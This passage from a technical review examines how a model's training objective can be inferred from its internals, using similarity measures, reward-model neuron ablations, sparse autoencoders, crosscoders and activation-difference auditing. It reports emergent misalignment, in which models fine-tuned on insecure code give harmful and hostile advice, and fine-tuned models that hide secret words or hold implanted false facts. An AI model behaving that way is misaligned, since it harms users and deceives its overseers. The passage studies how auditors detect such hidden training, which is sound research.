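| Procrustes | Finds the rotation that best lines up the two layers | 2.96 |
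| Linear predictivity | Predicts one layer from the other by linear regression | 2.09 |
| PWCCA | Finds the best-correlated directions and weights them by importance | 1.55 |
| SVCCA | Drops minor directions, then finds the best-correlated ones | 1.02 |
| Fusion of the seven | Combines the similarity graphs from all seven | 12.42 |

RSA starts by computing, for each pair of pictures, 1 minus the correlation between their activation vectors. PWCCA and SVCCA are versions of canonical correlation analysis, which finds combinations of units in one layer that correlate as strongly as possible with combinations in the other.

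Among measures that fit a mapping between layers, separation falls as the mapping becomes more flexible. Soft matching can only pair units, Procrustes can rotate, and linear regression can stretch and recombine units in any way. Suppose two networks are shown pictures of a red car, a blue car, a red cup and a blue cup. In network A, one unit gives +3 for cars and −3 for cups, and another gives +1 for red and −1 for blue. Network B has the same two units with the sizes swapped, ±1 for the object and ±3 for the colour. Both layers hold the same information, but A arranges the pictures mainly by object and B mainly by colour, so CKA between them is only about 0.22. Linear regression can predict each layer perfectly from the other by dividing one unit by 3 and multiplying the other by 3, so it gives the highest possible score.

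If a loss mainly changes which distinctions a layer emphasises, a measure that allows free rescaling removes the evidence. A loss probably does more than that, since the car photographs in the study of nine losses suggest that it can also change how much a linear classifier can extract. Wu and colleagues leave open whether the flexible measures gave weak results because all families share the same information or because the measures themselves have shortcomings.

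The fusion method turns each measure's similarities into a graph whose points are networks. Over several rounds, it strengthens links that appear in many of the graphs and weakens links that appear in only one. It doesn't use the family labels, so its d′ of 12.42 isn't circular. But some of the gain probably comes from the procedure, because each round moves networks with the same neighbours closer together, which shrinks the spread in the denominator of d′. Plain averaging of the measures separated the families much less well.

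The families in the table combine architecture with training method, so no d′ there measures the effect of the loss alone. The closest to a controlled comparison is between supervised and self-supervised networks of the same general type. Wu and colleagues report that RSA, CKA and soft matching separate these reliably, particularly the convolutional ones. But even here, the self-supervised convolutional networks are all ResNet-50s, while the supervised ones range from AlexNet, a much older design, to ResNet-152.

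When Wu and colleagues grouped the networks by fused similarity, without reference to their families, self-supervised ResNets ended up closer to self-supervised transformers than to supervised ResNets. Training method mattered more than architecture in that case. But ConvNeXt and Swin grouped with MAE, a self-supervised method that reconstructs hidden parts of a picture, although neither design is defined by masked reconstruction. Inferring the training loss from the groups would therefore have given the wrong answer for both families. When the researchers used CIFAR-10 pictures instead of ImageNet ones, the supervised groups stayed the same but the self-supervised ones changed.

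### Which pictures, which layer

In *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets*, Ciernik and colleagues compared 64 image models on 23 datasets to test how much the similarity between models depends on the pictures used. They checked whether pairs of models that were relatively similar on one dataset were also relatively similar on another. The correlation between datasets averaged 0.756, with a standard deviation of 0.124, so the ordering of pairs mostly carried over, but far from always. Aircraft photographs and medical images agreed least with the other datasets. Comparisons among self-supervised models were the most stable, while comparisons between supervised models and image-text models, which learn to match pictures with captions, were among the least stable.

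When Ciernik and colleagues plotted the models by similarity, the models grouped most clearly by training objective. Image-text models and most self-supervised models formed their own clusters, and there were no obvious clusters by architecture or size. But in this collection, training objective and training data were closely linked. Only image-text models had trained on the largest datasets, none of them had trained on ImageNet, and every model trained on the larger ImageNet-21k was supervised. The image-text models could equally have clustered because they were trained on so many images.

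A smaller problem is that the layer measured changed with the training objective. Ciernik and colleagues typically used the penultimate layer for supervised models, the average pooling layer for self-supervised models and the image encoder's output for image-text models. They suggest that the self-supervised representations may lie further from the models' task behaviour, and that this could explain part of their result.

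Even within one layer, which models group together can depend on which vectors are compared. Vision transformers split a picture into patches and keep a vector for each patch, plus one for the whole picture, called the CLS token. According to *Teaching Matters* (2022), the CLS tokens in the last layer tend to group by type of training, with supervised models and the image-text model CLIP fairly close to each other. In the same layer's patch vectors, CLIP and the supervised model have little in common, while MAE, which learns by reconstruction, is close to two models trained to match altered copies of a picture.

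### Early layers and distant losses

Kornblith and colleagues found that networks trained with different losses were nearly the same until the last few blocks. Wu and colleagues describe "fingerprints" that tell model families apart, but they took their main measurements from the penultimate layer, where Kornblith and colleagues' study of nine losses also found large differences, so the two results do not necessarily conflict. In an appendix, Wu and colleagues look at three depths and find that the pattern of which networks resemble each other changes more with depth under CKA than under soft matching. This would be expected if much of the objective's effect lay near the output.

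The similarity between networks also depends on how different their losses are. *Objectives Matter* (Shekhar, Bordes and colleagues, 2023) compared vision transformers with the same architecture, trained on ImageNet with three self-supervised methods. MoCo-V3 and DINO both train a network to give similar vectors to two altered copies of a picture, while MAE trains it to predict the pixels of hidden patches. MoCo-V3 and DINO matched closely through the early and middle layers and differed in the last three of the twelve blocks, much like the ResNets trained with nine losses. MAE was very different from both, starting in the early layers. The first quarter of its layers resembled the first half of the other two networks' layers, and the early and middle attention modules of MoCo-V3 resembled none of MAE's.

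So the rule that a loss affects only the last layers seems to hold for losses that train networks to do similar tasks, and to fail when one loss trains a network to recognise pictures and another trains it to reconstruct them. MSN, another model in the study, hides parts of the picture as MAE does, but uses a matching loss like DINO's. Its activations were closer to those of the matching models, which suggests that the difference comes from the loss and not from the hidden patches.

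Shekhar and colleagues also tested whether objective or architecture matters more, by comparing a transformer and a convolutional network trained with similar objectives, and then two transformers trained with different ones. For the matching objectives, the pair that shared an objective was consistently more alike. For reconstruction, the two pairs scored about the same when the layers were at similar depths, and the pair that shared an objective was more alike only when the layers were further apart. They conclude that objective matters more than architecture in both cases, but the reconstruction results support this only weakly. They also found that fine-tuning MAE for classification made it more like the matching models, which fits the idea that later training can remove the trace of an earlier loss.

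Other comparisons found the opposite. *The Triangle of Similarity* (2026) reports that architectural family is the primary predictor of similarity under both CKA and Procrustes. Its transformers form one cluster, whether trained with labels, captions or self-supervision, and its convolutional networks form another. In pathology, *MOSAIC* (Chanda and Madiraju, 2026) cites an earlier study of six models for reading tissue slides, which found no consistent evidence that a shared type of pretraining makes representations more alike.

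These rankings depend on which networks a study includes. Architecture will seem to matter more than the loss if the networks differ much more in architecture than in loss, and vice versa. Studies that fix the architecture and the data are more dependable. They find that changing the loss changes the late layers clearly more than changing the starting weights does, and that a drastic enough change of loss also changes the early layers.

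### How far to trust CKA

Because CKA compares dot products, an input with an extreme activation vector can dominate the result. The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) describes an experiment in which researchers took two identical sets of activations and moved the vector of a single example in one set. CKA fell almost to zero, though the classes remained just as easy to separate. The same researchers also altered several layers to produce CKA scores they had chosen in advance, with almost no effect on the network's function.

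CKA can also fail to detect changes that reduce a model's accuracy. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* describes another test, in which researchers removed principal components from a layer's activations. CKA remained high even after the model's accuracy had dropped by more than 15 percent. Conversely, *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* (2021) reports that a layer from one network can replace a layer in another after a suitable linear mapping, and that the combined network can perform well even where CKA has dropped significantly.

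The result can depend on the choice of similarity measure. Chanda and Madiraju compared pairs of six pathology models that summarise whole slides, and found a correlation of just 0.129 between linear CKA and PWCCA scores. They put more weight on CKA because they had few slides relative to the width of the layers, and canonical correlation works poorly under that condition. CKA itself has several variants, and *A Framework for Standardizing Similarity Measures in a Rapidly Evolving Field* (2024) shows that they can give different results on the same data. According to *Getting aligned on representational alignment* (2023), the choice of statistical estimator alone can change the score a lot. It is therefore risky to compare scores from different papers.

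A measure that separates models well by training isn't necessarily the best at tracking their behaviour. *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (2021) tested how well measures reflected differences in behaviour. Procrustes did well on most tasks, but none of the measures detected differences in accuracy on one stress test. Wu and colleagues found Procrustes clearly worse than CKA at separating model families.

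### Do larger models converge?

In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that models converge on a shared representation of the world as they become more capable, whatever their architecture, training data or type of input. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) says that this convergence also occurs despite differences in objective, citing work on supervised and self-supervised networks. If so, it should become harder to infer the training loss from a model's layers as models grow.

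Some of the evidence for convergence may be an artefact of how researchers measured it. They commonly compare every layer of one model with every layer of another and keep the highest score. Deeper models have more layers, so a high score is more likely to turn up by chance. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) shows that the maximum CKA rises with the number of layers even when random numbers replace the activations. The paper proposes correcting for the score that chance would produce. After that correction, CKA no longer rises with model size, but an upward trend remains in measures that only check whether two models give an input the same nearest neighbours. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) describes the result as growing agreement on which inputs are neighbours, without matching agreement on the distances between them.

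A reply, *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026), disputes part of this. In BLOOMZ, a series of language models of different sizes, CKA still rises with model size after subtracting the average score for randomly paired inputs. Cutting every model down to 128 dimensions barely changes this trend, so the greater width of larger models doesn't explain it. Some of the paper's other tests are exploratory, and the matter isn't settled.

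Ciernik and colleagues found that vision models that performed well on datasets limited to one kind of thing, such as flowers, also had similar representations. On ImageNet, many pairs of models performed well but had representations that were not very similar.

Convergence wouldn't necessarily make models harder to sort. If the average similarity rose from 0.80 to 0.90 within groups and from 0.60 to 0.70 between them, with the same spreads as before, d′ would still be 4. Sorting would get harder only if the gap between the two averages shrank proportionally more than the spreads, and a general rise in similarity doesn't establish that.

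### From groups to names

In all of these studies, the researchers knew how each network had been trained before they compared activations. They needed that knowledge to calculate d′ and to recognise a cluster as "the self-supervised models". Sorting known models well doesn't show that a method can identify an unknown model's objective. To use similarity for that purpose, an examiner would need reference networks for every loss under consideration, preferably with the same architecture and training data, and would have to assume that the unknown network shares its loss with the reference networks it most resembles. ConvNeXt and Swin show how that assumption can fail, and the method cannot identify a loss missing from the reference set.

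The tests that Grigg and colleagues ran on their networks' final layers come closer to identifying the objective, because they check for effects that a particular loss should produce, such as similar activations for altered copies of a picture. But researchers have to think of a loss before they can test for it. They can realistically list the candidate training losses, since only a few are in common use. Target behaviours are far more varied, and the networks trained with nine different losses all shared one, sorting photographs into the same 1,000 classes. A whole-layer score is also a single number, so a CKA of 0.6 between two networks doesn't show which inputs they treat differently or what those inputs have in common.

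## Comparing single neurons and learned features

To find out what two models treat differently, researchers have to look at units smaller than a whole layer, which can be the network's own neurons or the features that a sparse autoencoder (SAE) extracts from the layer. In most of this work, "objective" means the target behaviour.

### Reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness

Tanwar and Atanasova (2026), in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, ran the most direct test at the level of neurons. A reward model is a language model with an extra output that gives a response a single score, and developers use these scores to train chatbots. Its training data are pairs of responses to the same prompt, one of which a person preferred. If *r* is the score, *p* the prompt, *y*⁺ the preferred response and *y*⁻ the other one, the loss is the average of

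−log σ(*r*(*p*, *y*⁺) − *r*(*p*, *y*⁻)),

where σ converts any number to one between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the preferred response pulls ahead.

The data came from HH-RLHF, a public collection of about 161,000 such pairs with separate helpfulness and harmlessness parts. Tanwar and Atanasova trained one kind of model on the helpfulness part, one on the harmlessness part and one on both. They started from six small language models (three sizes each of GPT-2 and SmolLM2) and used three random seeds, which gave 54 reward models. All the models were trained with the same loss. The target behaviour varies, and the training text varies with it because the two parts contain different conversations.

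The harmlessness and helpfulness models can be told apart by how they score responses, without looking inside them. XSTest, a set of safety prompts, includes requests that a chatbot should refuse and innocent requests that contain alarming words. The harmlessness models scored the better response higher in 98.7% of the first group and 5.8% of the second, so they preferred a refusal almost every time. The helpfulness models did so in 11.5% and 91.4%. Examining the neurons might show where in the models this difference lies.

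Tanwar and Atanasova selected neurons by averaging each neuron's activation over a set of texts and keeping the top 10%. They found the "helpfulness neurons" by running the helpfulness model on helpfulness data, and the "harmlessness neurons" by running the harmlessness model on harmlessness data. Both groups of neurons were concentrated in the late layers. But because the two models were run on different texts, the differences between the two lists reflect the texts as well as the models. A single model run on both halves of the data would also produce two somewhat different lists.

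### Switching the neurons off

Tanwar and Atanasova ablated the selected neurons, setting their activations to zero to see what changed. Without its harmlessness neurons, the harmlessness model lost an average of 12 percentage points on harmlessness tasks and gained slightly on helpfulness tasks. Without its helpfulness neurons, the helpfulness model lost 7 points on helpfulness tasks and gained about 5 on harmlessness tasks. They conclude that each set of neurons supports its own objective and inhibits the other.

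Simple damage would produce much the same pattern. In a comparison between two responses, a reward model that scores at random is right half the time, so breaking a model should pull its high scores down towards 50% and its low scores up. Most of the results move in this direction, as the XSTest scores illustrate:

| Reward model | Neurons set to zero | Should refuse | Should respond |
|---|---|---|---|
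| Harmlessness | None | 98.7% | 5.8% |
| Harmlessness | Its top 10% | 71.2% | 32.8% |
| Helpfulness | None | 11.5% | 91.4% |
| Helpfulness | Its top 10% | 27.5% | 70.1% |
| Both | None | 87.3% | 62.3% |
| Both | Neurons on both lists | 61.8% | 56.5% |
| Both | Neurons only on the harmlessness list | 82.3% | 68.5% |

The last row is the exception. Removing the neurons found only on the harmlessness list made the mixed model less likely to prefer refusals and more likely to prefer answers, which moved the second score further from 50%. Across the other safety tests, accuracy likewise fell on every test that rewards refusing and rose on both tests that reward answering, by 9.65 points on one of them. Random damage wouldn't produce this pattern. The paper reports an average drop of only 1.18 points for this ablation because the gains and losses nearly cancel.

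The neurons on both lists had a much larger overall effect. Ablating them lowered the mixed model's scores by 10 points on harmlessness tasks and 4.4 on helpfulness tasks. Tanwar and Atanasova then used activation patching, which copies activations from one model into another while it runs. They copied the shared neurons' activations into the mixed model, first from the helpfulness model and then from the harmlessness model. Each task scored +1 if both copies changed the result in the same direction and −1 if they changed it in opposite directions. The average on harmlessness tasks was −0.5, compared with 0.375 for randomly chosen neurons, so the same neurons seem to carry different values under the two objectives. On helpfulness tasks there was little difference, with an average of −0.039 for the shared neurons and 0.088 for random ones.

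Two controls changed how the neurons were chosen. One picked neurons at random, and the other picked those whose activations had changed most from the starting model, which is model diffing applied to single neurons. Ablating the neurons with the highest average activation had the largest effect. This is partly expected, because setting a neuron to zero disturbs the network more when its usual value is high. If a neuron's activations on three texts are 4.9, 5.0 and 5.1, zeroing it shifts every value by about 5, even though its activation barely differs between the texts.

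Mean ablation replaces each activation with its average, which removes only the variation between texts. Tanwar and Atanasova also tried this method but set it aside because the results varied much more than with zeroing. On data like their own training data, the six harmlessness models scored between 70% and 74% when intact and between 49% and 68% after zeroing. Under mean ablation, five of the six scored between 68% and 79%, about as well as when intact, and the sixth fell to 22%. For most of the harmlessness models, the variation in these neurons may therefore matter less than the main results suggest. However, four of the six helpfulness models fell below 50% under mean ablation. Zeroing can also push activations outside the range a network normally handles, as Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) note in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*.

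The size of the effect depends heavily on the starting model. Ablating the harmlessness neurons lowered scores on harmlessness tasks by 24.5 points in the largest SmolLM2, but changed almost nothing in GPT-2 Large. Tanwar and Atanasova attribute this to a peculiarity of GPT-2 Large, since ablating the neurons chosen by their other selection method also had little effect there.

### Whether the neurons could identify an unlabelled model

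The overlaps that Tanwar and Atanasova measured suggest that an unknown reward model's objective probably can't be identified by comparing its most active neurons with the lists for helpfulness and harmlessness. They divided the number of neurons on both lists by the number on at least one, and got about 50%. The mixed model's neurons overlapped by 60% with the helpfulness model's and by 50% with the harmlessness model's. Although harmlessness was half of its objective, the mixed model was no closer to the harmlessness model than the helpfulness model was, so overlap would not have revealed its harmlessness training.

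Some of the overlap comes from the choice of layers. Two random selections of 10% of all neurons would overlap by about 5% on this measure, but random selections that kept the number of neurons from each layer the same overlapped by 30%. The observed 50% is still well above that, which supports the paper's claim that the objectives share neurons. (If each list holds 10% of the network's neurons, a 50% overlap would mean that nearly 7% are shared, while the paper puts the figure at under 5%.) However, the overlap could be used to sort models by objective only if the 50% were well below the overlap between two models trained with the same objective and different seeds.

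The method also works only for models fine-tuned from the same starting weights, where neuron 200 in one copy corresponds to neuron 200 in another. A neuron's position in a list doesn't reveal what it responds to. Tanwar and Atanasova knew which neurons to call "harmlessness neurons" because they knew which model and data they had used. Their work helps explain a known objective but doesn't test whether the method can identify an unknown one.

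### Neurons compared with sparse autoencoder features

Researchers usually turn to SAEs because single neurons respond to unrelated things. Arora and colleagues argue that the field gave up on neurons too early. They looked for circuits that make a verb agree with its subject, as in "The parents … are" and "The parent … is", in Llama 3.1 8B. To score a circuit, they measured how strongly the model favoured the right form of the verb over the wrong one, which we can call *m*. A circuit's faithfulness is

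(*m* with everything outside the circuit ablated − *m* with everything ablated) / (*m* of the intact model − *m* with everything ablated).

If *m* is 4 in the intact model, 0 with everything ablated and 3.6 with only the circuit intact, faithfulness is 0.9. Completeness is the same calculation with the circuit ablated and everything else intact, so a perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0. Ablation here replaces activations with their averages instead of zeros.

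About 200 neurons were enough for near-perfect scores on both, roughly as few units as with SAE features. Each block of neurons computes its activations, multiplies them by a matrix, and adds the result to the residual stream. Circuits built from the activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits built from the outputs of that multiplication. Arora and colleagues suggest that this is because the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, which gives single neurons a special status that entries of the output lack. Using neurons also avoids the reconstruction error that an SAE introduces.

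This is encouraging for neuron-level comparison, but the researchers didn't choose the neurons from activations alone. They multiplied each activation by an estimate of how much changing it would affect the output, which requires running gradients back through the later weights. They also knew which behaviour they were explaining.

### Interpretable features in untrained networks

SAE features have one clear advantage for naming an objective, because a language model can write an explanation of each feature and researchers can test it. In one test, called fuzzing, a language model uses the explanation to tell examples that mark the words on which the feature was active from examples that mark the wrong words. The score is the AUROC, the chance that a correctly marked example ranks above an incorrectly marked one, so guessing gives 0.5.

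Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested whether a high score shows that a model has learned anything. They used Pythia, a family of open language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and trained SAEs on the residual stream of five versions of each model:

- the ordinary trained model
- the model at the start of training, before any learning
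- the trained model with every weight replaced by random noise of the same mean and variance
- the same, except that the model kept its trained input and output embeddings (the vectors for individual tokens)
- a control, in which the trained model received fresh random noise in place of each token's embedding

They then sampled 100 features per SAE, and Llama 3.1 70B wrote and tested the explanations. In the largest model, the curves for the trained version and the three randomised versions overlapped, while the control stayed close to chance. Measures of how well the SAEs rebuilt the activations were also broadly similar. The gap between the trained and randomised versions was wider in the smallest models, which fits an earlier finding by Bricken and colleagues that the scores separate trained from random single-layer networks.

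The randomised networks had no objective in either sense, so their interpretable features must come from the text and the architecture. Language is already sparse, in that any given word is absent from most sentences. Multiplying the tokens' vectors by a random matrix changes their directions but doesn't merge them, so an SAE can still find one direction per word. In toy experiments, Heap and colleagues found signs that random networks can also make their inputs look sparser, but they didn't establish whether this matters more than the sparsity already in the text.

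The trained and randomised models did differ in how many different tokens a feature responded to. Heap and colleagues measured this with entropy, which is zero if all of a feature's activity falls on one token and 2 bits if it is spread evenly over four. Entropy rose in later layers of the trained models but stayed low in the randomised ones. One feature in a randomised network was active on the letters "lat" in "latimes", "superlativeness" and the surname "Dovlatov". Another responded to "Stark" in "Starkville", the company name "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark". Only the trained models had features that responded to many different tokens and still matched their explanations well.

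If an SAE finds a feature for cake in an unknown model, the feature may reflect only the word "cake" in the text. Running the same SAE procedure on a randomised copy of the model would help check this.

Other tests distinguish trained from random models more successfully. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of SAE benchmarks, compares a trained language model with a randomly initialised one. Automated interpretability scores were only slightly higher for the trained model, in line with Heap and colleagues. But SAEs from the trained model did significantly better on most tests that use labels, including sparse probing. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) describes sparse probing as training a classifier on a small number of features to predict something like a text's language or a person's profession. Even without an SAE, a probe on the residual stream reached 94% accuracy in the trained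 model and 84% in the random one, so much of the information a probe finds in a language model evidently comes from the input text.

In image models, *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) compared SAEs trained on CLIP with two baselines, an untrained SAE and random activations, and found that the result depends on the metric. Scores that match features to labelled concepts were much lower for both baselines, while a score called MS hardly changed. Heap and colleagues had already limited their claim to the metrics. They thought that features from trained models can reflect real learning, but that a high average score does not prove it.

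Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised the SAE and kept the model intact. In one version, they fixed the decoder's directions at random values and trained only the rest. In a second, they let each direction move up to about 37° from its random starting point (a cosine similarity of 0.8). In a third, they fixed the encoder's weights. On Gemma 2 2B, these constrained SAEs scored nearly as well as ordinary ones on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90) and sparse probing (0.69 against 0.72), and matched them at using features to make targeted changes to the model's output (0.73 against 0.72).

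Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial activations from 3,200 known features, about 20 of which were active at a time. Some features were active in roughly one sample in 16 and others in fewer than one in 100,000. All four SAE designs accounted for about 71% of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7–9% of the features, and the best recovered 43%. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most common. An SAE is therefore likely to miss the rare features that a narrow behaviour would probably depend on.

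### Crosscoders

Barez and colleagues list instability across random seeds among the known failures of SAEs, so SAEs trained separately on two models may learn different features even where the models agree. As a remedy, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic proposed training one dictionary on both models at once in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (2024).

To compare a base model A with a fine-tuned model B, researchers run both on the same text and record their activations **h**_A and **h**_B at each token. One encoder reads both vectors and returns a single list of feature strengths *z*. Two decoders then rebuild the two activations from that list. Each feature *j* therefore has one strength, *z*ⱼ, and two directions, **a**ⱼ in model A and **b**ⱼ in model B. Training minimises

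‖**h**_A − ĥ_A‖² + ‖**h**_B − ĥ_B‖² + λ Σⱼ *z*ⱼ(‖**a**ⱼ‖ + ‖**b**ⱼ‖),

where ĥ marks a rebuilt activation. Afterwards, the researchers compare the lengths of each feature's two directions using ‖**b**ⱼ‖ / (‖**a**ⱼ‖ + ‖**b**ⱼ‖). A value near 0.5 means that both models use the feature about equally. Near 1, only the fine-tuned model seems to have it, which makes it a candidate for something that the fine-tuning added.

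The last term of the loss makes some of these candidates spurious. Suppose a concept contributes 1 unit to model B's activations and 0.15 to model A's, and λ is 0.4. Representing a contribution *c* with a length *n* adds (*c* − *n*)² + 0.4*n* to the loss. This is lowest at *n* = *c* − 0.2, or at zero if *c* is less than 0.2. The feature therefore gets a length of 0.8 in model B and 0 in model A, so it looks exclusive to B, the fine-tuned model, even though the base model also represents the concept more weakly.

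The penalty also allows a concept that both models represent to appear as two model-specific features. A shared feature of length 1 in both models adds λ(1 + 1) to the penalty whenever it is active with strength 1. Two separate features, one of length 1 only in A and the other of length 1 only in B, add the same amount when both are active with strength 1, so the penalty does not favour the shared version.

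Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) described both problems in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, where they compared the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. They devised a check called latent scaling. For each feature that seems exclusive to the chat model, it calculates the multiple of the feature's chat direction that best fits each model's activations. If the multiple for the base model is well above zero, the feature isn't exclusive to the chat model. Many of the apparently chat-only features failed this check.

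The repaired crosscoder replaces the penalty with a rule called BatchTopK, which keeps a fixed number of the strongest features across a batch of tokens and sets the rest to zero. The directions no longer shrink, because training no longer penalises their length. Splitting a concept into two features now uses two of the limited places, so training favours a single shared feature. The repaired crosscoder found chat-specific features that were easier to interpret, including several related to refusals and others for false information and personal questions.

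These features show what chat training changed without anyone labelling examples first, so they come closer to identifying an objective than a similarity score can. But chat training changes a model broadly, and much of the change appears in any conversation. A model trained on eight false facts about baking would give a crosscoder far less evidence to learn from, especially if the crosscoder's training text rarely mentions cake. Szablewski and colleagues got weak results from SAEs on models matched for behaviour, although auditors in other work have used SAE features to help uncover a hidden objective.

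### Persona features

The best-known feature comparison that exposed a change in behaviour concerns emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it misbehave broadly. Betley and colleagues first reported this effect in 2025. They fine-tuned GPT-4o to write code with security holes without telling the user about them, and the model also began to give harmful advice and hostile answers to questions unrelated to code.

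In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025), researchers at OpenAI looked for the cause of emergent misalignment. They took an SAE trained on GPT-4o's activations and applied it to the model before and after fine-tuning, using the same prompts. They ranked the features by how much their average activation increased after fine-tuning and kept the top 1,000. The ranking needs a reference model and suitable prompts, but no labels for what the features mean.

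They then tested the shortlist by steering, adding each feature's direction to the original model to see whether it could cause misaligned answers, and subtracting it from a misaligned model to see whether the misbehaviour depended on it. Several features passed. The one with the strongest effect, which they called the "toxic persona" feature, was most active on text that quoted morally questionable characters. Steering towards it made the original model misaligned, and steering away from it reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models. They could also use its activity to predict whether a model would be misaligned.

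The toxic persona feature is better evidence of the result of the training than of its content. Wang and colleagues found emergent misalignment after training on insecure code and after training on several kinds of wrong advice. An examiner who saw a high reading on this one feature could tell that something had gone wrong, but not whether the training data were about programming or medicine. Emergent misalignment is also unusually well suited to this method, because the change shows up on ordinary questions, so the researchers didn't need to guess a narrow trigger.

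### When an intervention counts as evidence

Steering the original GPT-4o towards the toxic persona made it misbehave, although nobody had trained that model to do so. An intervention alone can therefore show that a feature affects a behaviour, but not that the model was trained on a particular objective. Linking the feature to training requires a comparison with the reference model, such as measuring the increase in the feature's activity. That increase could be a side effect, so researchers also need to show that suppressing the feature in the fine-tuned model reduces the behaviour. The OpenAI study includes all three kinds of evidence, while the reward-model study relies mainly on ablation.

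Any large enough disturbance changes what a network does, so the effect also needs a suitable comparison. Ablating neurons with high average activations should be compared with ablating other neurons with equally high averages, which a random selection rarely provides. Adding a steering vector should be compared with adding random vectors of the same length. In the constrained SAEs that Korznikov and colleagues built, features confined to random directions worked as well for targeted edits as fully trained ones, so a successful edit doesn't show that the model itself uses that direction.

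When neurons are removed, the kind of change matters as well as its size. Scores that drift towards chance or a loss of ability on unrelated tasks suggest damage. Removing the neurons found only on the harmlessness list had a much smaller effect than removing the shared ones, but the kind of change was better evidence because the mixed model shifted from refusing towards answering.

A search through many features will turn up some that only seem to work. If each of 1,000 features had a 1% chance of passing a steering test by accident, about ten would pass. Repeating the test on new prompts, and on models trained with other seeds, would remove most of these false positives.

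## Activation differences between a language model and its fine-tuned version

Researchers can use crosscoders and SAEs to look for the effects of fine-tuning in a learned dictionary of features, but the dictionary requires extra training and can miss rare features. If they have a reference model, they can instead subtract its activations from the fine-tuned model's and try to interpret the difference directly. The difference is a vector of thousands of numbers, so the main problem is describing in words what it represents.

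### The Activation Difference Lens

*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* introduces the Activation Difference Lens (ADL), which applies three existing tools to one vector, the difference between the fine-tuned and original models' activations. ADL relies on the finding that training on a narrow subject shifts a model's activations even on unrelated text.

The researchers first measure the difference between the two models' activations at a layer halfway through the network, and average it over ordinary web texts for each of the first five tokens. This gives one vector per position. Averaging removes differences that depend on the text. If the models differ on three texts by 2.1, 1.9 and 2.0 along one direction, and by 3, −2 and −1 along another, the averages are 2 and 0, so only the constant difference along the first direction remains.

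The logit lens turns each averaged vector into a ranking of tokens. Patchscope (Ghandeharioun et al., 2024) also produces a ranking, but it uses the model itself to interpret the vector. The researchers write a prompt that repeats several words in the form "hello → hello" and ends with a question mark. While the model processes the prompt, they insert a scaled copy of the vector at the last token. If the model continues the pattern, the next token it predicts should be a word that matches the vector. The result depends on the scale, so a language model picks the best scale, and the researchers combine the results of several prompts. Patchscope worked better than the logit lens here.

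The third tool is steering. The researchers added the vector to every token position of the fine-tuned model while it answered 20 everyday prompts. This exaggerates the shift that the model already has. When they asked a model trained on risky financial advice for the barista joke, the steered answer began "Triple the risk to make returns?" For a model trained on false baking facts, Patchscope's top token was "Culinary".

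At each model's best position, 20% to 80% of Patchscope's top 20 tokens were relevant to the training. But the judge knew what the training was, as in Szablewski and colleagues' scoring of the logit lens. A harder test uses an examiner who doesn't know what the training was.

### An investigator agent and 33 models

To run that test, Minder and colleagues instructed GPT-5 to act as an investigator agent, forming hypotheses about the training and checking them. They gave the agent the token lists from ADL, along with one steered and one ordinary answer to each of the 20 prompts. The agent could then send a limited number of its own prompts, each to both the fine-tuned model and the reference model. It got no hints about what subject to look for.

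The researchers tested it on 33 model organisms, built from seven models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters:

- 20 had learned false facts from synthetic documents.
- Six had learned bad medical advice, risky financial advice or enthusiasm for dangerous sports, and showed emergent misalignment.
- Six kept a secret word.
- One had learned to love cats.

The secret-word models come from Cywiński and colleagues (2025), who based them on the game Taboo. Each model gives hints to help the user guess a secret word, such as "gold", without ever using the word itself. For the word "moon", a hint might be to look up on a clear night.

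A second language model, which was told what each model had been trained on, graded the agent's final description from 1 to 5. A 1 means that nothing was right. For the models trained on false facts, a 2 means that the description got only the topic right. For the misaligned models, a 2 requires either identifying the topic or recognizing that the advice is bad, and higher grades require both and more. For the secret-word models, a 2 requires something roughly related to the word, and a 5 requires identifying both the game and the exact word.

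The comparison agents had only chat access. They saw ordinary answers to the same 20 prompts and could then send 0, 5 or 50 prompts to both models. The agent with 50 was the strongest of these, and it still did far worse than an agent that had the ADL results and sent no prompts at all:

| Agent | Prompts it could send | Grade of 2 or more | Grade of 4 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| With ADL | 5 | 91% | 30% |
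| With ADL | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| Chat only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

According to the paper's abstract, the ADL agent is over 30 times better at identifying specific details. That ratio depends on the 1% in the bottom row, which is probably a share of individual runs, since one model out of 33 would be 3%. There were five runs per model, so 1% means only one or two successes. The gap between 91% and 39% is much more reliable. A statistical analysis of the grades, which included other language models as agent and grader, likewise found that access to ADL mattered most. Replacing GPT-5 with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the agent made no clear difference.

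The secret-word models were the exception. Chat-only agents did very well on them because the models openly reveal that they have been trained to play Taboo. Activations can add little when a behaviour appears as soon as a conversation starts. The chat-only agents were also a limited black-box test, since they had access to the models' text but not their output probabilities, which can reveal changes too rare to appear in a few dozen answers.

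For most of the 33 models, the vector could reflect the subject of the training text rather than the behaviour it taught. This would explain why the agent usually identified the topic but seldom the details. In the paper's baking example, which fits this pattern, the agent described training in "technical culinary instruction", with an emphasis on scientific terms and recipes, and scored a 3.

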